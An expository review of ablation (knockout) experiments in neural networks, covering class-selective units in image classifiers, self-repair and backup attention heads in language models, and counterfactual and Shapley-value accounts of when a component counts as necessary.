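Morcos and colleagues used three networks. The smallest had two hidden layers and classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The second had 11 layers and classified the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. The third was a 50-layer residual network for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The last two were convolutional networks, which apply each filter at every position in an image, and the researchers treated each filter's entire output, called a feature map, as one unit.

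They knocked out each unit by clamping its output to zero. On CIFAR-10, they had also tried clamping it to the unit's average output, but that did more damage, even though the average is normally the milder replacement. One possible reason is that many units in these networks already output zero on most images.

The researchers first measured how much networks depend on units in general. They knocked out more and more units in random order and plotted the remaining accuracy. Networks trained on images with shuffled labels, which they could only memorize, lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels. The researchers' explanation is that memorizing uses more of a network's capacity, so a random knockout is more likely to hit a unit the network uses.

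The same pattern appeared in networks trained without shuffled labels. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same design and data but different random starts, data orders and learning rates. The five networks that did best on new images withstood cumulative knockouts better than the five that did worst. In a separate set of 192 networks with varied training settings, robustness to knockouts had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy.

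The researchers then tested whether selective units mattered more than others by knocking out one unit at a time and comparing its selectivity with the rise in test loss. The rank correlation was only 0.095 on MNIST and −0.428 on CIFAR-10, where removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Almost all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. On ImageNet, too, removing selective feature maps did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

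Morcos and colleagues concluded that selectivity is a poor predictor of a unit's importance, and they suggested that highly selective units might be harmful. They also found that batch normalization, a step that rescales the signals inside a network, made networks less selective and more robust to knockouts. The correlations support the first conclusion much better than the second. If selective units harmed a trained network, removing them should lower its loss, not just raise it less than removing other units does.

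### Damage to particular classes

Removing a unit can greatly lower accuracy on particular classes while barely changing overall accuracy. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) knocked out units in networks trained on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One unit in a Places network responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

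Morcos's measure could miss this because, with 365 classes of equal size, a 50-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by 50/365, or about 0.14 points. Some classes also gained slightly when a unit was missing, which offset part of the loss.

More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer of the Places network lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when knocked out individually. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the largest of 365 drops will be large partly by chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's axes at random and knocked out the resulting directions, each of which mixed many units. The worst-hit class lost less accuracy than it did when they knocked out real units, so selecting the largest drop does not fully explain the damage to particular classes.

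They also removed units one at a time, choosing at each step the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered that class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units had a negligible effect.

Removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less but reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more. Zhou and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on units from three networks to predict, from a unit's selectivity for each class, which class's accuracy would fall most when the unit was removed. The classifier was right for 38% of the units in two other networks, compared with about 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes.

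A unit that responds to a single class often helps to recognize that class, at least in the network that contains it. How much it helps depends on the training method. Batch normalization and dropout, which switches off random units during training, both reduced how much removing a single unit hurt accuracy on particular classes.

Another property, the total size of a unit's weights, predicted both the overall damage and the damage to the worst-hit class. Engineers who shrink networks often use weight size to decide what to remove. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) ranks every individual weight in a network by size and tests how much accuracy each range accounts for, partly by removing the weights and retraining.

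### Comparing units in different layers

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, raised a different objection, that selectivity rises from the early layers to the late ones. Suppose two first-layer units have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them raises the error by 5 and 6 points, while two second-layer units have selectivities of 0.6 and 0.7, and removing them raises the error by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, removing the more selective unit raises the error more, but across all four units selectivity is negatively correlated with the increase in error, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

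Amjad and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on MNIST, on pictures of clothing and on CIFAR-10, with 35 to 50 random starts for each setup. They ranked the units by mutual information or by their own measure of selectivity, then knocked them out cumulatively from the top or the bottom. When they ranked all the units of an MNIST network together, removing the least informative ones did more harm than removing units at random. Most of those units were in the first layer, where they detected general features that the second layer needed.

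When the researchers ranked the units within each layer separately, the result generally reversed, and removing the most informative or most selective units did the most damage. They removed units cumulatively because redundancy often hides the effect of removing just one. In the last hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, they had to remove about 250 of the 500 units to destroy its ability to classify, although 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy.

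Mixing the layers can't fully explain Morcos's result. Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlation between selectivity and importance layer by layer on CIFAR-10, and it was still negative in the early layers and absent in the later ones. The convolutional networks in Morcos's study used batch normalization, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak link between selectivity and importance in networks that used it.

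### Why knockouts could not settle the question

All of these experiments removed units from networks that had trained with them. As Leavitt and Morcos objected, such experiments do not show whether a network needs to learn selective units at all.

A knockout removes a whole unit along with its selectivity, so it cannot test whether the selectivity itself is needed. Training a new network with one unit fewer would not help, because the remaining units could become selective instead. To test whether networks need selectivity, researchers have to train a network with all its units while discouraging them from preferring one class.

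Leavitt and Morcos did this by adding a term to the loss. Their networks minimized

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI},$$

where $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity index, taken first over the units in each layer and then over the layers. The researchers choose the number $\alpha$. When it is negative, selectivity adds to the loss, so training lowers it. With $\alpha = -1$, a network whose average selectivity is 0.35 has 0.35 added to its loss. A positive $\alpha$ rewards selectivity instead. The penalty doesn't apply to the output layer, where each unit stands for one class and has to be selective.

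The experiments used 20 networks at each setting, each trained from a different random start. The networks were ResNet18 and ResNet20, which are residual networks, and VGG16, an older convolutional design. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Network and images | Average selectivity, normal training | Average selectivity, with penalty | Change in test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
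| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | Up 2 points, from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | No detectable change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.09 (2.5-fold cut) | No detectable change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.01 (20-fold cut) | Down about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | About 0.07 (5-fold cut) | Down 0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 (10-fold cut) | Down about 1 point |

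On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy fell only when the penalty reduced average selectivity to less than about 0.10. Even the weakest reward for selectivity lowered accuracy in all three network designs, and a strong reward reduced accuracy on Tiny ImageNet to about 25%. In ResNet20, the reward also left many units permanently silent, but it still lowered accuracy when Leavitt and Morcos switched to a kind of unit that can't get stuck this way.

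These networks show that good classification does not require as much selectivity as normal training produces. This is compatible with what Zhou and colleagues found, because a normally trained network can depend on its bed unit to recognize bedrooms even though a network trained under the penalty recognizes them by some other means.

### Whether the selectivity had only moved

The penalty applies to single units, so a network could in principle keep the penalty low by storing the same information in combinations of units. Suppose one unit outputs 10 for cats and 11 for dogs, and another outputs 10 for both. Their selectivities are about 0.05 and 0. Subtracting the second output from the first gives 0 for cats and 1 for dogs, which is perfectly selective. The next layer can do that subtraction with two weights.

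Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways. They first used canonical correlation analysis, which treats two layers as identical if one layer's outputs are a rotated, stretched or shifted version of the other's. If the penalty had only moved selectivity into combinations of units, penalized networks should have differed from normal ones no more than they differed from each other. They differed more at every setting except the weakest penalty on Tiny ImageNet. This shows that the penalty did more than move selectivity into combinations of units, but not that it eliminated selectivity.

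The second, more direct check searched each layer for the set of perpendicular directions with the highest average selectivity, which gives an upper limit on the selectivity a rotation could recover. Averaged over the network, that limit fell as the penalty grew stronger, but it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. Selectivity in those layers may therefore have survived in combinations of units, just before the output layer, which requires it.

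Another experiment suggests that the later layers differ from the early ones. When Leavitt and Morcos penalized class selectivity in only the first three layers, accuracy rose on Tiny ImageNet and barely changed on CIFAR-10. Penalizing it in only the last three raised accuracy by less than half a point on Tiny ImageNet and lowered it on CIFAR-10.

### What the penalty leaves untested

The gain of 2 points is hard to interpret because this experiment changed only the loss, whereas retraining without a component normally changes only the architecture. Lower selectivity may have helped, or the extra term may have improved generalization in some other way, as many penalties on a network do. The runs that rewarded selectivity show that not every extra term helps, but penalizing selectivity could still have helped through a side effect. A penalty of similar strength on a property unrelated to class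 would be a useful control.

Both checks for hidden selectivity also covered only linear combinations of units, and a network might have learned a substitute that they can't detect. The main results are overall accuracies, which can hide losses in a few classes, as Zhou and colleagues had shown.

Penalizing selectivity worked less well in a larger experiment. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai, Morcos, Leavitt and colleagues (2023) trained a 50-layer residual network on the full ImageNet dataset. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training data. It then fell over the next few passes in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers. Penalizing selectivity in the early and middle layers from the beginning made the final network significantly worse. Starting the penalty after five passes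 made little difference.

Knockouts at different stages of training partly supported this. In two of the three early and middle groups of layers, removing the most selective units did more relative damage early in training than later, but removing random units did even more damage there at every stage. In the last group, removing selective units did more damage than removing random ones throughout training.

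The 2020 conclusion therefore doesn't hold for every network. Penalizing selectivity from the start of training helped ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet but hurt the larger network on ImageNet. The two experiments differed in network size, images and which layers were penalized, so it isn't clear which difference caused the opposite results.

### Selective units in language models

Recent work has found very selective units in language models. These models have no image classes, so "selective" usually means responding to a particular subject or type of word. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) compared language models of up to 30 billion parameters and studied their "Rosetta neurons", units whose responses closely match those of a unit in a separately trained model. A model with ten times as many units has roughly three to five times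 as many Rosetta neurons, so their share shrinks. Rosetta neurons also become more selective as models grow, while the other units remain unselective on average.

Dravid and colleagues used the output of a single Rosetta neuron that responded to JavaScript to pick out JavaScript from code in several languages. It found nearly all of the JavaScript examples with few errors. Another unit that also responded to JavaScript did little better than random selection. Knocking out the whole population of Rosetta neurons sharply worsened the model's predictions. Similar units appear in separately trained models, which shows that training tends to produce them, but a model trained to avoid them might still do well.

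Groups of units can also matter more for one subject than for another. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, removing neurons associated with the domain being tested lowered accuracy more than removing neurons associated with other domains. This held in every domain, whether the neurons' outputs were replaced with zero, the average, or their outputs on an alternative input. Using outputs from the alternative input lowered accuracy the most, because they pushed the model toward a wrong answer.

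Single units can still look unimportant. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model built to have readable units, one of which distinguishes function words, such as "the", from content words. Knocking out that unit changed the model's next-word predictions by a negligible amount, less than 0.001 nats (the usual measure of a language model's loss). The paper attributes this to redundancy, because many units carry the same distinction, and recommends removing the direction those units share.

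Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, proposed a similar test that compares the damage from removing selective units with that from removing selective directions, which combine several units. If removing the directions did more damage, the network would depend more on selectivity spread across units than on selective units themselves. This comparison would improve on single-unit knockouts, but it would still test a trained model. To find out whether language models need to learn selective units, researchers would have to train one under a penalty like the one used for image classifiers and compare its loss with that of a normally trained model.

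## Why can removing an important component change so little?

Many of the knockouts of selective units barely changed overall accuracy. A unit can be doing a job and still have little effect when removed. The simplest explanation is passive redundancy, where other components were already doing the same job. Suppose a later unit outputs 1 whenever at least one of two detectors fires. When both fire, knocking out either one leaves the output at 1, and nothing else in the network has to change.

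Removing an important component can change little because later components may change their output in ways that partly make up for the loss, which is called self-repair. Suppose one component adds 3 to the score of the right answer and a later one adds 1. After we knock out the first, the later one adds 3.5, so the score falls from 4 to 3.5 instead of to 1. The later component adds more because the signals it receives have changed, even though its weights are the same.

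### Direct and total effects

A transformer keeps a running total, called the residual stream, at each position in the text. Each attention layer and each feed-forward layer computes something from the total and adds the result to it. The feed-forward layers consist of units that process one position at a time. After the last layer, a normalization step divides the total by a measure of its size, and a final matrix turns it into a score, called a logit, for every possible next word.

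The residual stream is a sum, so each component makes its own contribution, called its direct effect, to the logit of a given word. The total effect is the change in the logit when a researcher knocks out the component and lets the later layers recompute their outputs. If a head has a direct effect of 2 and no later component responds to it, knocking it out lowers the logit by 2. If the logit falls by less, later layers have made up the difference.

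Comparing a component's direct effect with the effect of knocking it out helps distinguish redundancy from self-repair. In the first example, each detector acts only through the later unit, so it has no direct effect, and knocking it out changes nothing. In the second example, the direct effect is 3, but the effect of the knockout is only 0.5.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across self-repair in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They were studying how it completes sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured performance as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. This difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of sentences.

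Three heads in the later layers attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output, so the researchers called them name movers. To check that they had found every such head, they knocked out all three at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

Eight other heads now had large direct effects on the answer. Wang and colleagues called them backup name movers. Before the knockout, four had closely resembled name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had mostly copied "John".

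*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the backups take over when the name movers are knocked out. The knockout lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct effect of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Repeating the knockout with the backups held at their outputs from the intact model lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so the backups' response was protecting the answer. This further drop is about half of the 1.11 that the backups had added, perhaps because other components also adjusted to the freezing.

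These backups were already contributing a little in the intact model. A completely dormant backup would be harder to find. Gong and colleagues prove that measuring single components in an intact network can't always distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing, so they look for backups after removing the main heads.

### The Hydra effect

GPT-2 small was trained with dropout, which Wang and colleagues suggested had made it robust to missing parts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and tracked the logit of the intact model's most likely next word. They knocked out one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on a different prompt,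 and averaged the results over 15 such prompts.

For most prompts and layers, knocking out a layer lowered the logit by less than the layer's direct effect, even though a knockout removes that effect and can also disrupt later layers that depend on the layer. The drop in the logit and the direct effect were poorly correlated in all but the late layers.

To see where the difference came from, McGrath and colleagues compared every later layer's direct effect before and after the knockout. In one example, when they knocked out the attention heads in layer 18, the heads in layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. This is called the "Hydra effect", after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace the ones it lost.

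In the intact model, many late feed-forward layers lower the logit of the leading word, an effect called erasure. When an earlier layer no longer supported that word, these layers lowered its logit less.

Compensation tracked the layer's direct effect most closely after knockouts of layer 23, out of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. The response was strongest in the middle layers, where the extra attention and reduced erasure together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Reduced erasure accounted for more of the compensation when later layers were knocked out, and for almost all of it at layer 23. Knocking out early layers did great damage even though they had almost no direct effect, because so much of the network depended on their output.

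### Single heads on ordinary text

Factual prompts and sentences about Mary and John are a tiny part of what a language model processes. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore tested several families of models on general text. For Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, they used a million tokens (words or pieces of words) from its own training data. They knocked out one head at a time, using resampled outputs, and defined

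$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. A resampled output usually does nothing to support the correct token, so $\Delta\text{DE}$ is roughly minus the original direct effect. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and the knockout changes the logit by −0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

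Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was rarely complete and varied enormously from token to token. For the same head, self-repair could be close to zero on one token and larger than the direct effect on another, in which case the knockout raised the logit of the correct token. When Rushing and Nanda removed one head in Pythia-410M that had substantial direct effects, the results bore no clear relation to those effects. A knockout can therefore have an average effect near zero and still do real harm on many tokens.

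### Repair by rescaling

Part of the compensation doesn't involve any other head or unit. In some of these models, only the final normalization comes after a head in the last layer, yet removing that head changes the output by less than its direct effect.

Let $r$ be the final residual stream, $S$ the number that the normalization step divides it by, and $u$ the vector that converts the result into the correct token's logit. The logit is then $r \cdot u / S$. A knockout adds some change $\Delta h$ to the stream, which also changes the divisor to $S'$. The new logit is $(r + \Delta h) \cdot u / S'$. Direct effects use the original divisor, so $\Delta h \cdot u = S\,\Delta\text{DE}$, and subtracting the old logit from the new one gives

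$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Knocking out the head changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% rescaling amplifies everything that remains, which restores 0.19 of the 0.5 that the knockout removed.

The divisor is proportional to the length of the residual stream, and removing a head usually makes the stream shorter. Rushing and Nanda suggest this happens because heads that support the same word tend to add vectors pointing in similar directions. They tested one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with a resampled one, on 99% when they used the average and on all of them when they used zero. The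 amount of self-repair therefore depends partly on the replacement value.

They estimate that rescaling compensates for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. Elsewhere they describe this as up to 30% of the self-repair, but they calculated it as a share of the direct effect. The estimate covers only the tokens on which each head mattered most. They also capped the ratio for each token at 0 and 100%, because the raw values were too extreme to interpret. The estimate is therefore better evidence that rescaling matters than of how much it matters.

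On narrower tasks, rescaling seems to matter less. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* attributes at most 4.5% of the responses it checked to rescaling. When Gong and colleagues kept the normalization fixed at its original values, the backup heads in GPT-2 small still gained about 80% as much importance as they did when it could change.

Attention contains a similar mechanism. Each head gives every earlier position a score, and the softmax function converts these scores into weights that add up to 1, so lowering one weight raises the others. In an example from *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025), two positions each have a weight of 0.5 and carry the value 1, while a third has no weight and carries 0. The head outputs 1. If we delete either of the first two scores, its weight moves to the other position and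 the output is still 1. If we delete both, the output falls to 0. An earlier component that helps set one of those scores will therefore look unimportant in a knockout. Edin and colleagues prove that estimates based on gradients (how much the output changes when a score changes very slightly) go wrong for the same reason.

### Components that push the other way

Rushing and Nanda traced the reduced erasure in late layers to individual units. They knocked out one head just before the last feed-forward layer of Llama-7B, which has 11,008 units. On more than 40% of the tokens they examined, a single unit compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. Such units often lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the knockout, but they differed from token to token. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no unit ranked among the top ten compensating units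 on more than 16% of tokens.

When a head's direct effect differs from the drop caused by knocking it out, either measure can be misleading. With erasure, the direct effect is misleading. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later unit responds by subtracting 0.7. Knocking out the head removes both changes, so the logit falls by 0.3. The formula gives a self-repair of 0.7, but the head contributed only a net 0.3 to the intact network, which the knockout measures correctly. With a backup head, the knockout is misleading because it understates the main head's contribution, which the intact network received in full.

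According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, self-repair is mostly the release of opposition that was there before the knockout. Its experiments asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two units accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers varied the signal from these units in steps instead of deleting it. Call its strength $\lambda$, with 1 for the intact signal, 0 for a signal that doesn't distinguish true from false, and −1 for the signal belonging to the opposite answer. They then measured how much each later unit, or combination of units, contributed to the right verdict, and fitted

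$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda.$$

A true backup would stay at its resting level until the signal became weak enough, then switch on. A counterweight opposes the signal in proportion to its strength, so plotting its contribution against signal strength would give a straight line with a negative slope $\gamma$. Of the 81 units and combinations tested, 68 had a reliable slope, which was negative in 52. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two new strengths fairly well, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91.

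On this account, a counterweight subtracts less because there is less to subtract from, and no part of the network detects the loss. The same pattern held for seven of the ten heads the researchers could test in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. It also fits Gong's finding that the backups' response grew as more name movers were removed. The evidence is still narrow because it comes mostly from one kind of question and the researchers selected the units for their links to words about truth and falsehood.

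### Why networks repair themselves

Language models normally run with all their layers, so it isn't obvious why training would make them robust to losing one. Dropout would explain this, but self-repair occurred without it in McGrath's model. Dropout may still strengthen the effect. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that compensation for one name mover in GPT-2 small increased steadily as the model was trained further on the Mary and John task. The paper suggests dropout as one possible cause but doesn't test this.

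McGrath and colleagues conjecture that if ordinary training steps occasionally break a component, networks that can cope with the breakage will learn better. They call this natural dropout, but present no direct evidence for it.

Rescaling follows from the arithmetic of normalization, so it needs no such explanation. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models had learned to repair themselves, but became more cautious after finding this effect. A knockout can put a network into a state that no input would produce, and more of the apparent repair may be a side effect of that.

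Another possible explanation is iterative inference, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer reduces the remaining error. For example, several heads may be able to copy a name. The first one to do so also leaves a signal that the name has been copied, and later heads then do less. If the first head is removed, that signal is missing, so a later head copies the name.

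Some evidence supports iterative inference. Rushing and Nanda added one head's output back into its own input in GPT-2 Medium, and its direct effect shrank in proportion to how much they added. The backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text, and they start copying names in the Mary and John sentences if researchers feed them the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. However, some heads contribute more when they receive their own output, and heads with basic functions, such as looking at the previous token, don't seem to show self-repair. Iterative inference may therefore explain name copying but not much else.

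*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed alternative explanation. It suggests that smaller models build up too much support for the right name in their middle layers and that later heads suppress the excess, so if a knockout reduces the support, the suppression shrinks too. In the four smallest of six Pythia models, the right name's lead peaked before the last layer and then declined, while in the two largest it was greatest at the output. Suppression heads lowered the lead by about 1.1 logits in the 410-million-parameter model and by only 0.2 in the 12-billion-parameter one. Suppression also tended to grow with the excess during training, although this doesn't prove that one caused the other.

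Networks can also tolerate damage to their input without being trained to do so. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers to continue number sequences, using only intact sequences. When they corrupted 40% of the numbers, their main model still gave the right answer about half the time. All of its components were working, so this is a different kind of repair from compensating for a missing component.

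### How much repair varies between models

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether self-repair depends on model size. In each Pythia model, they removed heads that support the right name, choosing enough of them to remove a direct effect of roughly 0.8 logits. They then repeated the knockout while holding the main backup heads and the suppression heads at their original outputs.

| Pythia model | Direct effect removed | Fall in logit difference | Fall with responses held fixed |
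| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the three smaller models, the logit difference rose slightly after the knockout, so these heads would have looked useless or even harmful. The three larger models lost more than half of the direct effect. Holding the responses fixed made the damage much worse in every model, which shows that the larger models have protective responses too. With the responses fixed, the 2.8B model lost twice the direct effect that the knockout had removed, so holding components fixed can itself cause damage.

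The trend with size may not extend to other tasks. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Knocking out the five main induction heads reduced this ability by 3.6% to 63.7%, depending on the model. Two of the larger models, GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, lost less than 5%. These knockouts don't show whether other heads responded to the loss or were already doing the same job.

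Self-repair seems to be weak in tabular models, transformers that predict missing labels in tables of data. A 2026 test knocked out one layer at a time in four of these models, on 15 datasets, and compared each layer's direct and total effects. Only 0 to 11% of layer-dataset combinations showed a clear direct effect that later layers made up for. In 16 to 78%, the layer had little direct effect and removing it changed little. The test classed these layers as redundant, though some may have done nothing useful in the first place. It covered only tasks with two possible labels, but it suggests that self-repair is not a general property of transformers.

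### What a null result leaves open

If knocking out a component doesn't change a network's average performance, the component may be idle or redundant. Later components may have compensated for its removal, or another component may already have been canceling its contribution. Gains on some inputs may also have offset losses on others. Average performance alone can't distinguish these cases. Measuring the component's direct effect and looking at individual inputs narrows the possibilities, and holding later components fixed shows whether their response mattered.

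In practice, self-repair hides fewer important components than one might expect. Rushing and Nanda point out that it is usually incomplete, and that a few components matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out after partial repair. Self-repair is more likely to hide components of borderline importance, or components tested on a narrow set of prompts, where repair can be complete.

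If knocking out a component doesn't worsen performance on the full training distribution, and the smaller architecture can incorporate the fixed value that replaced the component's output, then a network can perform as well without it. The component may still have been necessary for training to find good weights. GPT-2's backup heads developed in a network that had name mover heads, and knocking out the name movers afterward can't show whether the backups would have developed without them. Finding no effect on sentences about Mary and John supports an even weaker conclusion, because the same heads may be essential for other text.

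## What does necessary mean when several components can do the same job?

A knockout is a counterfactual test of whether the behavior would have failed if the component had been absent. Philosophers use the same test to decide what caused an event. David Hume wrote in 1748 that without the cause, the effect would never have existed. David Lewis built a formal theory on this idea in 1973, in which an event E depends on an event C if E would have occurred with C and would not have occurred without it. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that research on how neural networks work takes such theories for granted.

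The test runs into trouble when two causes could each have produced the effect alone, as redundant components can.

### Two rocks and a bottle

Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at the same bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so the shattering depends on neither throw, although nothing else broke the bottle. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

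Now suppose Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later. This is preemption, where one cause produces the effect and a backup would have produced it otherwise.

Mueller classifies the backup heads in GPT-2 small as a case of preemption, and says that an ordinary knockout would find the main component but miss the backup. The knockout finds the main component only if the backup compensates incompletely. If the backup compensates perfectly, removing either one alone doesn't change the output, so the test misses both.

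Lewis thought a chain of dependences was enough to link a cause to its effect, even if the effect did not depend directly on the cause. But such chains can also link events that we wouldn't call cause and effect. In a standard example, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking and the ducking depends on the boulder, yet the hiker would have lived if the boulder had never moved. Preemption also remained a problem, and doubts about it led Lewis to revise the theory fairly radically, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*.

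The hiker's case matters for networks because a component can be necessary for an intermediate result without being necessary for the output. Marks and colleagues (2024) studied how Pythia-70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists. They found a signal in one of its later layers that promotes the next number, but their method kept only components that affected the model's output, and they found none that produced this signal. Mueller repeated the search with the signal itself as the effect to explain, and found detectors for particular numbers. These fed detectors for sequences of numbers, which fed detectors for increasing sequences.

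Real networks rarely give all-or-nothing results, but the problem remains when a later unit's output levels off. Suppose two units each add 6 to the input of a later unit, which has a bias of −3 and uses the logistic function to convert its total into a number between 0 and 1. Its output is 0.9999 with both units, 0.95 with one and 0.05 with neither. Removing one unit lowers the output by only 0.05, while removing both lowers it by 0.95. A researcher who tests units one at a time and ignores effects below 0.1 would discard both.

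It is unclear how often this happens in large language models. Mueller notes that redundancy is common in them, but that nobody had yet shown a group of components that were all active and could fully replace one another. More often, redundant components' effects add up, so removing any one does some measurable damage.

### Either one, or both

An example with two components, A and B, shows what the test can and can't detect. The behavior scores 1 when it works and 0 when it fails. If either component is enough on its own, removing one leaves the score at 1, and removing both lowers it to 0. If the behavior requires both, removing either one lowers the score to 0, and it stays there when the other is removed too.

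When either of two components is sufficient for a behavior, as with the two equal inputs, only the pair is necessary, meaning that at least one of them must remain. When the behavior requires both components, each is necessary and neither is sufficient.

Adding components back produces the opposite pattern of effects. If we remove both components and then restore only A, the behavior returns when either one is enough but not when both are required. Mueller therefore recommends both removing a component when it is active and inserting its signal when it isn't.

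Larger networks can combine the two arrangements. Suppose a behavior works if A and B are both intact, or if C and D are both intact. Removing A alone has no effect, and neither does removing A and B, because C and D remain. Removing A and C stops the behavior. Four of the six possible pairs stop it when removed, so a joint knockout that has no effect may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong pair.

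In this case, philosophers call A an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a set of conditions that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. *Lost in translation*, which discusses causation in the brain, argues that individual factors in complex systems generally play this role, and that looking for one necessary link in a chain suits only simple systems.

### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides a group's result among its members. To compute it for components, one starts with all of them removed and restores them one at a time in some order. A component's credit is the change in performance when it returns, and its Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders.

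If either A or B suffices, whichever is restored first raises the score from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing. If both are required, the first adds nothing and the second raises the score from 0 to 1. Each component comes first in half of the orders and second in the other half, so A and B each have a value of one half in both cases.

In general, let $N$ be the set of all $n$ components, and let $v(S)$ be the performance when only the components in $S$ are intact. The Shapley value of component $i$ is

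$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

*Neuron Shapley* (2020), which applies the formula to units in neural networks, proves that two units get equal values if they contribute the same to every subset of the others. A and B are interchangeable in both arrangements and their values must add up to 1, so each gets one half. Each would also get one half if it simply added half of the performance.

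The Shapley value doesn't distinguish between two components that can each do the job alone and two that are both required. Let $a$ be 1 when component A is intact and 0 when it is missing, and define $b$ the same way for component B. The performance is $a + b - ab$ if either component suffices, and $ab$ if both are required. The Shapley value splits each term equally among the components in it, so A gets $1 - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}$ in the first case and $\tfrac{1}{2}$ in the second.

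*Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, 2005) describes an additional measure that does separate the arrangements. It is the Shapley value of A and B treated as a single component, minus the value that each has when the other is missing. The result is negative when the pair is worth less than the sum of its parts, as with redundancy, and positive when it is worth more.

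| | Either suffices | Both required | Each adds half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
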